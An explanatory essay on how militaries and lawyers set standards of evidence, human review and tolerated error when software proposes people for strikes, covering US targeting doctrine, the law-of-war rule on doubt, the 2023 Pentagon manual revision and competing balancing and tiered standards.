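# Standards of evidence, review and error when software nominates people for military strikes

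## What does it mean for software to nominate a target?

A target nomination is a proposal to put a person or an object on a list for possible attack. It comes before a commander approves the attack. Intelligence staffs have long written these proposals by hand, using photographs, intercepted calls and informants' reports. Since the 2010s, some armed forces have given part of the work to software, which searches records about many people and picks out those who resemble known targets. Leaked documents describe US analysts doing this with phone metadata in Pakistan, and unnamed Israeli officers have described lists of this kind in Gaza, though the Israeli military disputes their account. Every US combatant command uses Maven, a digital mission-control platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

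Governments publish some of their doctrine and their legal manuals, but most of what is known about their forces' practice comes from leaks, anonymous sources and official denials, so the source of each claim matters. The arguments are mainly about how strong the evidence against a person must be, how long a human must examine it, and how many mistakes a force will tolerate.

### Proposing and firing

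Software that nominates targets is a decision-support system. Such a system may propose a target, estimate the harm to civilians or suggest a course of action, but by definition a human operator makes the final decision (Wolf, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, 2025). By contrast, Pentagon Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ..." (discussed in Just Security, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, 2026). Under the same directive, a semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

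A program that only produces a list of names for an officer doesn't fire anything, so a directive about weapons covers it awkwardly at best. According to the Just Security article, it is unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall in the Pentagon's scheme. By July 2026 the White House had ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The House Armed Services Committee added a clause to its version of the 2027 defence bill that would extend the directive to mission planning. One analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change".

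The label "decision support" means that a person makes the final choice, regardless of how much judgment that choice involves. It applies whether an officer spends a day on one person's file or clicks through a list.

### One nomination from start to finish

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a public edition of US targeting doctrine, divides targeting into six phases, some of which can overlap. In the first phase, the commander sets objectives, priorities and the criteria for identifying targets.

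Suppose an analyst then suspects a man of commanding an armed group's mortar teams. The second phase, target development, begins when the analyst enters him as a "target development nomination" and opens an electronic folder for intelligence, planning and legal information about him. A separate Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction explains how to build these folders and has an annex on individuals. One edition that became public includes a warning in bold type that careless target development can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies (Aftergood, 2016, *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*).

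Once the folder meets an intermediate standard of completeness, the man goes onto a list of candidate targets. The commander may then ask the intelligence agencies to vet him, which means checking whether the command has understood who he is and what he does. The Joint Chiefs reserve vetting for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or of dual civilian and military use, because vetting everyone would strain the agencies and take attention away from the hard cases. The agencies' answers "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target". NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) leaves vetting to the member states.

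During validation, a board or similar body checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders on when a force may shoot. The United States, in a reservation to the NATO text, describes this as a review by intelligence staff, operations staff and a legal adviser. A candidate who passes goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the command has limited how its forces may act against that person. Hospitals, schools and other protected places belong on a separate no-strike list.

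The doctrine uses "nomination" again here, for the requests that air, land and naval components make to attack validated targets in a particular period. The staff merge these requests into one prioritised list. In the third phase, planners match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians. In the fourth, the commander approves, rejects or changes the list. Where civilians may die, the doctrine forbids making the decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

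The fifth phase is the mission itself, which US doctrine breaks into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting, engaging and assessing; NATO adds an "exploit" step before assessing. Fixing the man means locating and identifying him. At this point the force needs positive identification, which the doctrine describes as drawn from observation and analysis of the target's characteristics. The staff must also check that a strike planned earlier still makes sense. The sixth phase, combat assessment, measures how effective the operation was, not whether the analyst was right about the man.

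In what the doctrine calls dynamic targeting, a target appears unexpectedly and the staff may have to complete these steps within the current 24-hour period. The same general standards of rigour apply, although the staff may know the target in less detail before the strike. Whether or not time is short, a target counts as fully developed when "sufficient target intelligence exists" to meet the operational and legal requirements, a test that sets no numerical threshold.

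### Where the software comes in

In the story above, a person suspected someone and then gathered evidence about him. A scoring system instead starts with records about a whole population, gives each person a score and proposes those above a threshold. The first reason anyone has to suspect the mortar commander may therefore be his score, which then becomes the first item in his folder.

Wolf breaks the process into stages to show where it can go wrong. Lawyers and commanders first decide which class of people they may attack, such as the members of a certain armed group. Somebody then chooses a method for sorting people into that class and the features to sort by. The force next sorts people using that method, and finally has to identify and locate each person it has put in the class. Soldiers who meet an armed man at a checkpoint usually need to complete only one of these last two stages,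 by deciding either whether he is a member of the group or whether he is the particular person they are looking for. A force that uses a scoring system has to decide both, at different times and often from different data. The system may wrongly class a teacher as a fighter, or it may class a fighter correctly and the force may then track his phone and attack the cousin who now carries it.

Software can enter at other points too. INSS's *The Pentagon’s AI-First Doctrine* (2026) summarises American media reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude and other AI systems for intelligence analysis, target identification and simulations during the 2026 strikes on Iran. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine, which it has not published. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that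 a human operator initiates each action under the existing rules, while the revision envisages AI starting some steps under a human supervisor. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets on their own.

Speed is the main attraction of using software to nominate targets, and it also worries critics. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That average of one every 86 seconds leads people to ask how long anyone looked at each target, but it doesn't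 measure this, since many teams work in parallel and may have prepared targets long before. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing that September warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can check it.

### Who may lawfully be attacked

Whether a nomination is a mistake depends on the law. International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and requires the warring parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to direct attacks only against military objectives. The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel are not parties to it, but Schmitt and Schauss note in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019) that the United States generally accepts the provisions they discuss as customary law.

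Members of a state's armed forces are lawful targets, apart from medical and religious personnel. So are members of an organised armed group that is fighting in the conflict. Everyone else is a civilian, and an attacker may target a civilian only "for such time" as that person takes a direct part in the hostilities. Schmitt and Schauss give the example of someone digging a hole beside a road. If the hole is for a bomb, the digger is taking part; if it is for a drainpipe, he is not, and from the air the two may look the same. Lawyers also disagree about when the window of participation opens and closes. (For cases of doubt about a person's status the Protocol has a doubt rule, which treats the person as a civilian.)

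Membership is hardest to establish in armed groups, because many issue no uniforms and keep no roll that an enemy could consult. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took the position in 2009 guidance that only members with a "continuous combat function" may be targeted at any time. Their lasting role is to prepare, carry out or command acts that amount to direct participation in hostilities. Schmitt and Schauss hold that any member may be targeted at any time, which is also the position of a number of states and of the US Defense Department's law of war manual.

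Maddocks (2024), in *A Living Document*, shows what the choice means for particular people. On the ICRC's reading, a group's cook and its recruiter are civilians unless they also fight. More surprisingly, a man who builds roadside bombs for the group or repeatedly smuggles weapons to it is also a civilian, unless he does so for a specific operation. Maddocks grants that the rule is clear but objects that it ignores work the group's fighting power depends on. The rule also treats the two sides unequally, because a soldier in a state army's supply corps is a lawful target at any time, while his counterpart in the armed group is not.

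The US manual removes that imbalance, but Maddocks thinks it may create the opposite one. Its signs of membership include entering safe houses that are closed to outsiders and travelling with members to remote places. Several come from American court cases about detention at Guantánamo Bay, where the legal authority to hold someone was wider than the authority to kill him. Where an armed group governs territory, ordinary residents may have little choice but to use its guesthouses and roads. The manual also expects a former member to show "clearly and affirmatively" that he has left, which is hard for someone who still lives under the group's rule. Maddocks finds the American approach reasonable overall but wants its list of signs rewritten.

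The broader test is much easier to automate, because phone records and cameras capture where people travel, where they stay and whom they spend time with. Nobody can infer a "continuous combat function" from a location history in the same way. Whoever labels the examples used to train a system to recognize members also has to adopt one of the two definitions, perhaps without noticing.

### Counting the mistakes

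In an invented example, a system scores 1,000 residents of a town on how closely they resemble known fighters. Of these, 100 actually belong to the armed group, and for now every member counts as a lawful target. The base rate, the share of real targets in the population searched, is therefore 10 per cent. The force sets a cut-off score, and the system nominates everyone above it.

| | Proposed | Not proposed | Total |
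|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the group | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Everyone else | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of real targets that the system fails to nominate, here 20 of 100, or 20 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly nominates, here 45 of 900, or 5 per cent. The wrong-nomination share is the share of names on the list that are wrong, here 45 of 125, or 36 per cent. Some authors call this last figure the "rate of false positives", which makes it easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, since both count the same 45 people.

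Moving the cut-off trades one kind of mistake for another. Suppose the force raises it, and the list shrinks to 72 members and 18 others. The false-alarm rate falls to 2 per cent and the wrong-nomination share to 20 per cent, but the system now misses 28 members, up from 20. The cut-off is the software's closest equivalent to a standard of evidence, but only a rough one, because a score of 70 out of 100 need not mean a 70 per cent chance that the person is a fighter.

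If human reviewers then catch 36 of the 45 wrong names on the first list and remove no real members, their detection rate is 80 per cent. Of the 89 names left, 9 are still wrong, about one in ten. Reviewers with a minute for each name may or may not do as well.

The ICRC's definition of a member excludes cooks, recruiters and others with no combat function. If 40 of the 100 people previously counted as members in the same town fall into that group, and 30 of those 40 are among the 125 people the system nominated, the number of wrong nominations rises from 45 to 75, or from 36 to 60 per cent of the list. A force that states how much error it tolerates therefore tells outsiders very little unless it also says whom it counts as a member.

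## How much doubt does the law of war allow?

Even with a settled definition of who belongs to an armed group, a commander may not know whether a particular man does. The man may wear ordinary clothes and carry no papers, and the intelligence about him may conflict. The treaty rule for such cases is one sentence long, and lawyers have argued for almost fifty years about how much doubt triggers it.

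### Two articles and a missing threshold

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, an attacker must consider a person to be a civilian in "case of doubt". Article 52(3) sets a presumption for objects, but only those "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as a place of worship, a house or a school. An attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using such an object to make an effective contribution to military action must presume that the enemy is not. This presumption does not cover transport and communications facilities, although Schmitt and Schauss think that doubt can also rule out an attack on objects outside the presumption.

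Read literally, Article 50(1) would forbid an attack on anyone about whom the attacker had the slightest doubt. Schmitt and Schauss reject that reading, because states have always attacked some targets despite some doubt, and ask how much doubt is too much. The Geneva conference that drafted the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 did not settle that question. Some delegates wanted a sharper rule that soldiers could understand more easily. Australia proposed that a person whose status was in doubt count as a civilian until somebody established otherwise. Belgium and Britain proposed that the person's protection last until there were reasonable grounds to suppose that he was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected both proposals. It changed only "presumed" to "considered", to avoid a clash with the rules on prisoners of war.

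The delegates debated an exception for buildings in zones where opposing troops are in contact. Its supporters argued that soldiers in such danger would not respect the presumption. The exception failed, although the conference's rapporteur had warned against requiring "something we know in advance is unlikely to be lived up to". Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, two law professors at West Point, recall the warning in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of posts by several lawyers.

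The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol applies the rule to people who have committed no hostile act but whose circumstances make their status seem doubtful. They count as civilians until more information arrives. Michael Bothe, Karl Josef Partsch and Waldemar Solf, who had taken part in the conference, wrote that the rule requires attackers to act honestly on the information they have, not on "mere speculation". This rules out attacking on a guess but leaves open how much stronger the evidence must be.

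### How governments and courts have read the rule

The Netherlands has one of the strictest versions of the rule. If there is "any uncertainty" whether a person is a genuine civilian, he gets the benefit of the doubt until there is proof to the contrary. The legal scholar Adil Haque writes in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* that Spain and the Special Court for Sierra Leone have taken a similar line. On this view, an attacker needs the same high degree of certainty however much time he has to decide.

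Britain, by contrast, declared on ratifying the Protocol in 1998, and repeated in its 2004 military manual, that a commander must first assess the information available to him from all sources. He must treat the person as a civilian only if "substantial doubt" remains, and even then the rule does not override his duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. France made a similar statement.

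Neither text quantifies "substantial", and lawyers disagree about the proviso on troops. Schmitt and Schauss think military circumstances help determine whether the doubt is substantial enough. Haque reads the proviso as an exception that permits an attack despite substantial doubt if holding fire would endanger the troops or their position. Such an exception could deprive the rule of much of its effect, since soldiers on patrol in hostile territory are nearly always in some danger.

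In 2003 a trial chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia addressed the question in the case of Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose troops shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. It held that nobody may attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe" that the target is a combatant, judged from the attacker's position and with the information he had. Schmitt quotes this passage with approval in his own post for the Articles of War series. Under this standard, an officer who honestly takes a shepherd for a gunman breaks the rule if no reasonable person in his place would have done so. But the judges were deciding when an attack becomes a crime, and a force could well ask more of its officers.

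A manual on air and missile warfare, written by experts and published at Harvard in 2009, also relies on reasonableness. It bars an attack when there is enough doubt to make a "reasonable attacker" in the same or similar circumstances hold back. This standard is hard to apply because people who disagree about a strike will usually disagree about what a reasonable attacker would have done.

The ICRC's 2009 guidance ties the required certainty to what an attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances, which include the intelligence he has, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision would do to his own forces or to protected people and objects. Whether the required certainty should rise and fall with the stakes, and by how much, is a separate dispute. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law contains no separate rule on doubt, but its commentary calls for a careful assessment of whether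 there are "sufficient indications to warrant an attack" and adds that "one cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious".

The Israeli Supreme Court drew on that commentary in its December 2006 judgment on targeted killings, *Public Committee Against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel*. The court allowed the practice only under conditions. It treated members of militant groups as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. The army needs well-founded information before it puts a civilian in that category, and it must have thoroughly verified his identity and activities. The court described the army's burden of proof as heavy. In case of doubt, the army must verify carefully before it attacks. After an attack, an independent investigation must examine, among other things, whether the army identified the right person.

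This standard is more demanding than the British formula, and unlike the others, it makes the attacker answer for the identification afterwards. But the judges were considering strikes that the army planned in advance against individuals it had been following, and they had less reason to consider a soldier with seconds to decide. They also did not express the heavy burden as a probability, so two officers could both accept it and still disagree about whether the same file meets it.

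Haque applied several of these readings to a real strike. On 21 September 2015, US-led coalition aircraft destroyed the Razzo family's homes in Mosul, killing four people. The coalition's partly redacted report cited intelligence that Islamic State was using an adjacent building. Drones had filmed the homes for a total of 95 minutes over three days. The footage showed no women or children. It showed unarmed men opening and closing a gate for vehicles, which the coalition took as a sign of "access control". The coalition concluded that the strike was lawful.

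Haque objects that men opening a gate fits a family home as well as a headquarters, so the footage should not have raised anyone's confidence. He thinks the strike was unlawful under the Dutch, British, ICRC and "reasonable attacker" readings, because there was plenty of doubt and the report mentions no danger to troops and no disadvantage to waiting. He concedes that the redactions rule out a definite verdict. If he is right, the choice between the readings mattered less in Mosul than the habit of treating evidence that fits both explanations as support for one. But he also thought the strike might have complied with the law as the Pentagon then understood it.

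### The American reversal

The Pentagon published its Law of War Manual three months before the Mosul strike. The manual stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", and that no rule stopped commanders from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), which compares the old and new wording, the Pentagon reasoned that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to ignore their duty to keep military targets apart from civilians. The manual did rule out attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". Beyond that, commanders were to decide in good faith.

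Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman urged the Pentagon in 2016 to correct the passage. They wanted it to recognise a presumption of civilian status at least where the officer has little or no reason to think the person is a fighter, where most of the evidence points to a civilian, or where the officer is "not fairly confident" that the target is lawful. The Pentagon revised the manual twice that year but kept its denial of such a presumption.

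Other American texts were hard to reconcile with it. In 1999 the United States joined a treaty on mines and booby traps that contains the same sentence about houses and schools as Article 52(3). The government had told the Senate that this obligation was already customary law for all weapons. A 2019 Army and Marine Corps handbook instructed troops to treat people and objects of doubtful status as civilian, though as a matter of practice, not law.

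In July 2023 the Pentagon changed its position. Under the revised manual, commanders "must presume" that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* calls this a "legal duty". The presumption also covers a civilian's conduct. If nothing indicates that a person belongs to the armed forces, nobody may attack him unless the information, evaluated in good faith, indicates that he is taking a direct part in hostilities.

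The revision does not say how strong that information must be. The decision-maker needs an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is lawful, but the manual says there is no "fixed standard of evidence or proof". What is reasonable depends on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians if the decision is wrong, the risk to friendly forces and the expected military advantage. Commanders may attack "even if they have some doubt", provided they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target and limit harm to civilians. A footnote warns against confusing the presumption with the complex rules of evidence that courts use.

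So the Pentagon changed the assumption a commander starts from but didn't define how much evidence is needed to depart from it. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, found that the changes were significant as an interpretation of the law but created confusion about how to carry them out. They are also less binding than they might appear. The Defense Department's general counsel, Caroline Krass, wrote when the manual came out that it gives the department's views and not necessarily those of the US government as a whole.

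### Is "presumption" the wrong word?

Nasu and Watts objected the day after the revision appeared, calling the word "presumption" a misnomer. They rest part of their case on the edit of the 1970s, in which the delegates wrote "considered" for people but kept "presumed" for buildings. They think the two words should therefore mean different things. To a lawyer, a presumption suggests burdens and standards of proof, which may suit a tribunal deciding whether a captive is a prisoner of war, but not a frightened soldier with no legal training. The linguistic argument is weaker than it looks, because Bothe, Partsch and Solf state in their commentary that "considered" here means "presumed" and that the edit changed nothing of substance.

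Their argument about scope is harder to dismiss. The Protocol protects a person in case of doubt, whereas the American text applies before any doubt has arisen. Nasu and Watts fear that soldiers will learn from it to see everything around them as civilian until they have disproved it, which is more than the Protocol's own members have accepted. They ask whether the presumption will make soldiers hesitate in combat, whether a commander can lift it on behalf of individual soldiers, and whether critics will use it to accuse American troops of unlawful killing. Bill Boothby, a retired British air force lawyer writing in the same series, agrees that the word "presume" is ambiguous. He thinks readers could confuse the rule about doubt with the separate rule that anyone who is not a lawful target is a civilian. He also accepts the Pentagon's refusal to set a fixed standard of proof, since commanders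 often rely on information that a court would not admit.

In reply, Schmitt gives the word less weight. There is a presumption, he writes, "or more accurately, an obligation to identify the target as a military objective", and an attacker has to meet that obligation whatever it is called. He grants that the legal term could make troops too cautious. Soldiers ask whether a target is lawful, not whether they have rebutted a presumption, and Schmitt relies on training and rules of engagement to keep it that way. He thinks the harder problem is deciding when uncertainty makes an attack unlawful, which neither word solves.

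The two sides also disagree about whether Article 50(1) is customary law, which matters for states that have not joined the Protocol. Schmitt cites a 2004 appeal judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal as support for the view that it is. Nasu and Watts call the matter unsettled, because nobody has rigorously shown that states follow such a rule in combat out of a sense of legal obligation. Such evidence is hard to get because states rarely reveal how they choose targets.

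In most cases the choice of word probably changes little, since both sides allow an attack despite some doubt and forbid one based on speculation. It could matter when an officer feels sure on little evidence. An officer who trusts a ranked list of names, for example, is likely to have few doubts. Under the Protocol as Nasu and Watts read it, he might answer that he never had a doubt to resolve. The 2023 manual requires him to have information that indicates a lawful target, however confident he feels. He would also fail the *Galić* test, but only if his confidence was unreasonable.

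The 2023 wording appears unchanged as of December 2026. No later revision has been found, and a 2026 article in Lawfare quotes the passage on civilian objects as the current American rule. Schmitt (2026) also cited the manual in July, in *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*.

The revised manual mentions practices that counter the mental biases behind mistaken identifications, which the Pentagon had set out in its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm. Rose and Allam (2026) report in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut the civilian-harm programme, which had developed alongside the revision, against the advice of senior officers. They reported in August that he might partly restore it. Boothby doubts the manual's view that measures against bias go beyond what the law requires.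 He thinks that if a force knows that bias leads to wrong identifications and that training reduces bias, the training is among the precautions the law already requires.

### A man digging beside a road

Suppose a drone crew watches a man in civilian dress digging beside a road at dusk. The crew needs to know whether he is burying a bomb. Article 50(1) does not quite fit this case, because it concerns doubt about whether a person is a civilian, and the man may well be one even if he is burying a bomb. The ICRC's guidance and the 2023 American manual both extend protection to people when the doubt is about what they are doing.

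If the crew has seen only the digging, it is hard to find a reading of the law that permits an attack. The digging fits an innocent explanation as well as a hostile one, as did the behavior of the men at the gate in Mosul. It would probably have counted as speculation even under the 2015 American manual, which had no presumption of civilian status.

Now suppose that two bombs have exploded on the same stretch of road this month, and the man stops and crouches whenever a car comes near. The analysts think it more likely than not that he is laying a third. The Dutch reading still protects him, because there is some uncertainty. The British reading depends on whether the remaining doubt is substantial, and an officer could argue that either way. The evidence probably does not meet the Israeli court's heavy burden, because nobody has verified who he is or what he is putting in the ground. Under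 *Galić*, it might now be reasonable to believe that he is taking part.

For the ICRC and the "reasonable attacker", much depends on the traffic. If the army has closed the road, the crew can keep watching and send engineers in the morning. Waiting then carries little risk, while a mistaken strike could kill a farmer. If a convoy that nobody can reach by radio is two minutes away, waiting might kill the people in it, and the same evidence might be enough to justify a strike. The British proviso about protecting troops also becomes relevant here, though it helps the commander less if he could stop the convoy. The same factors are relevant under the 2023 American manual. The presumption protects the digger at first, but the two earlier bombs and his behaviour are information against him, and the commander has to judge in good faith whether they are enough.

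If the camera then shows him lowering an artillery shell into the hole and running a wire from it, even the Dutch reading should allow the attack. The readings differ only when the evidence is suggestive but incomplete. But if the man covers the hole and walks home, the crew may be certain of what he did and still not know whether he legally counts as taking part in hostilities when they fire.

### Where the agreement ends

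Lawyers who disagree on most other points in this debate accept that speculation cannot justify an attack. The 2015 manual ruled out attacks based on speculation, even though it denied any presumption of civilian status. The 2023 manual gives the example of a "military-aged male", whose age and sex may be relevant but are not enough without additional information. Boothby reads this as excluding the crudest form of signature strike, in which an attacker selects unknown people because they fit a pattern. The 2023 manual also forbids attacking a person when there is no information that they are a fighter or are taking part in the fighting.

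There is no agreed amount of evidence above that minimum. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, treats the presumption for persons as customary law but describes the level of doubt that triggers it as "unsettled". Its experts could not agree on whether there is a presumption for objects. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, by contrast, had a presumption for objects but none for persons.

No court or government has defined "substantial", "reasonable" or "heavy" as a percentage, and most military lawyers would resist doing so. Software still needs a cut-off score, and none of these texts provides one. They also don't settle whether a high score alone counts as information that a person is a fighter or is only a more elaborate kind of speculation.

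## Should the required certainty vary with the stakes?

The ICRC's guidance and the 2023 American manual both let the required certainty depend on the consequences of a mistake, but neither gives a method for setting it. The simplest method is an expected-value calculation. Scholars disagree about whether it gives the right answer and, if it doesn't, what should replace it.

### A simple balancing rule

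Let p be the probability that a man on a list is a real target. Let B be the value of hitting a real target and C the cost of killing a civilian by mistake, in the same units. An attack gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. If holding fire counts as zero, attacking is at least as good on average when

pB ≥ (1 − p)C, which rearranges to p ≥ C/(B + C).

Suppose a force thinks that killing a civilian by mistake is nine times as bad as hitting an ordinary fighter is good. Then C = 9 and B = 1, and the force needs a probability of 9/10, or 0.90, that it has identified the target correctly. If the target is a local commander worth three ordinary fighters, B = 3 and the required probability falls to 9/12, or 0.75. A force that is 80 per cent sure of a target's identity could therefore attack the commander but not the ordinary fighter.

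The more valuable the target, the less certainty the formula requires, with no minimum. The required certainty is one half when B = 9, one quarter when B = 27 and one tenth when B = 81.

The rule applies to each person, not to a list as a whole. In the invented town of 1,000 residents, moving from the stricter cut-off score to the looser one added 35 names, only 8 of them members of the armed group. The longer list is still 64 per cent correct overall, which hides how much less likely the added people are to be members: 23 per cent on average. With C = 9, the force would have to value each hit at more than 30 to justify attacking the added people.

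The required certainty also depends heavily on what B measures. If the force can attack the same man next week with better information, the only losses from holding fire tonight are what he does in the meantime and the risk that he disappears. A commander worth 3 in total may therefore be worth 1 or less tonight, which brings the required certainty back to 0.90 or higher.

Few officers would accept that anyone can measure how good a hit is or how bad a mistaken killing is. But a fixed cut-off implies a ratio between the two, even if no one has considered it. A force that attacks at a certainty of 0.75 treats a mistaken killing as three times as bad as a hit is good, and one that attacks at 0.90 treats it as nine times as bad.

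### Value of the target or kind of target?

Schmitt and Schauss defend a fuller version of this calculation. They start from the idea that every rule on attacks balances military necessity against humanity. The rule of proportionality does so openly, since a large enough military advantage can justify a large expected loss of civilian life. They apply the same reasoning to identification, so that the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. Their condition for a lawful attack is

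VDE · PDE > VUH · PUH.

VDE is the value of the effect the attacker wants, and PDE is the probability of achieving it. VUH is the weight given to unintended harm to civilians, and PUH is the probability of that harm. PDE is the product of the probability that the identification is correct, the probability that the strike kills the target, and the strength of the link between his death and the effect. PUH is the probability of a mistaken identification multiplied by the probability that the strike kills.

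Schmitt and Schauss illustrate this with an insurgent commander who is thought to be in a certain building. Live drone video of him walking in makes the identification more certain than an informant's report from several days ago. He is more likely to survive if the building is concrete than if it is wood. The attacker's aim may be to disrupt the group's command, and his death won't do that for long if the group soon finds a capable successor, though a short disruption may be enough if the attacker is about to launch an operation. Where the disruption is valuable enough, they would accept "a significant likelihood of misidentification", but the same doubt about a lower-level fighter might rule out the attack.

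When a strike targets a person, the chance that it kills him is usually the same whether he is the commander or a civilian, so it cancels out. The simple rule then applies, with B reduced if his death may not produce the intended effect. With C = 9 and an effect worth 3, the required certainty is 0.75 if killing him is sure to disrupt the group, and 0.90 if there is only a one-in-three chance that it will. So a force that expects the group to replace its leaders quickly needs better evidence that someone is a leader before attacking him.

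Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula mechanically and decline to name a threshold. In his Articles of War post, Schmitt adds that disciplined attackers do most of this analysis intuitively. That may be true of a commander reviewing one file, but not of an engineer setting a cut-off for thousands of people.

The comparison with proportionality is the weakest part of their case. Proportionality concerns bystanders, whom the attacker does not aim at, whereas the victim of a mistaken identification is the person he aims at. In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) argues that what he calls the "Balancing Approach" ignores the moral difference between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally. In many situations, he writes, it would let soldiers kill people who are probably, or even "almost certainly", civilians. The arithmetic supports him, because the required certainty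 falls below one half as soon as B exceeds C.

Schmitt and Schauss can reply that they already exclude attacks based on speculation. Schmitt's 2016 proposal with Hathaway and Lederman would also protect anyone whom most of the evidence showed to be a civilian, and adding that condition would keep the required certainty from falling much below one half. But the protection for probable civilians would then come from the added condition, which the balancing formula does not justify.

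In practice, the intelligence that identifies the man usually supplies his rank as well. If an analyst mistakes a driver for a commander, that error lowers the certainty the formula requires.

Corn's *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (2012) avoids this problem by tying the standard to the kind of target instead of its value. Corn, a former special assistant for law of war matters to the US Army's top lawyer, starts from the fact that soldiers and police officers must both act reasonably on incomplete information. American courts have spent decades deciding how much information makes a search or an arrest reasonable under the Fourth Amendment. The least demanding standard comes from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective watched three men pacing and peering into a shop window, patted one of them down and found a pistol. The government conceded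 that the detective lacked probable cause, but the Supreme Court upheld the search because he had acted on specific facts, not a hunch.

Corn proposes four tiers on this model:

| Proposed target | Standard | What the commander needs |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy troops, equipment and facilities | Reasonable suspicion | Some specific fact, read in the light of military experience |
| Normally civilian property | Probable cause | A fair probability, even if other explanations remain |
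| Apparent civilian in an area of active combat | Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not that he is taking a direct part in hostilities |
| Apparent civilian outside the conflict area | Clear and convincing evidence | Information that excludes every other rational conclusion |

The lowest tier lets artillery fire at places where an enemy army following its own doctrine would probably be, even though nobody can see it there. People get more protection than property, partly because a mistake about a person nearly always puts a life at risk and partly because Corn thinks civilians take part in hostilities less often than civilian buildings are put to military use. He rejects proof beyond reasonable doubt as a single standard for all attacks because it would be too inflexible for battle. He also rejects it for distant strikes because he finds it too closely tied to the courtroom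 and its meaning too unclear.

Under Corn's scheme, a commander and his driver who both live among civilians in a combat area get the same protection, so nobody gains by exaggerating a target's rank. Military lawyers can also teach its four categories before a deployment more easily than they could teach a formula.

The tiers assume the commander knows what kind of target he has, but he often doesn't know this about a man on a list. The staff need only a reasonable suspicion if they treat the man as enemy personnel, but much more if they treat him as an apparent civilian. The nomination itself might put him in the lowest tier, because it describes him as a member of an armed group.

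Corn's article partly answers the question. He justifies the lowest standard by pointing to a regular enemy force's uniforms, equipment and bases. He thinks the judgment is harder when a commander has to infer a man's status from his habitual conduct, and he asks for more certainty in that case. Most of the people a scoring system finds would then belong in the last two rows of the table. But Corn also says the law presumes members of organised armed groups to be targetable, so a government that wanted the lower standard could quote him.

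Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* gives a good reason for requiring stronger evidence for a strike in a quiet country than in a war zone, which may otherwise seem odd. Far from the fighting, commanders tend to have plenty of intelligence, days or weeks to decide, several chances to strike and no troops in danger, so it would be unreasonable for them not to seek a high level of certainty. The article quotes John Merriam, an American army officer, who wrote that at a high headquarters "reasonableness may very well approach certainty", while a small-unit commander under time pressure needs much less.

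On this reasoning, the time and information available matter more than how close the strikes fall to the front. A list that a headquarters prepares days ahead should meet a standard near the strict end, even for strikes close to the front. Schmitt and Schauss also tie reasonableness to the circumstances. They dislike the US military's term "positive identification", which it defines as "reasonable certainty", because the word "positive" suggests a fixed threshold.

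### A floor under the balance

Haque lets the required certainty vary with the stakes, but only above a minimum. A soldier may not intentionally kill someone unless he reasonably believes that the person is a combatant, however much the attack would achieve. According to Schmitt and Schauss's summary of his 2017 book *Law and Morality at War*, the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not. It must also be weighty enough to justify forming a belief instead of suspending judgment. In Just Security, Haque calls this "a clear preponderance of reliable evidence". He thinks the coalition's evidence about the Razzo homes in Mosul fell short of that minimum, so on his view the military value of the buildings could not have justified the strike.

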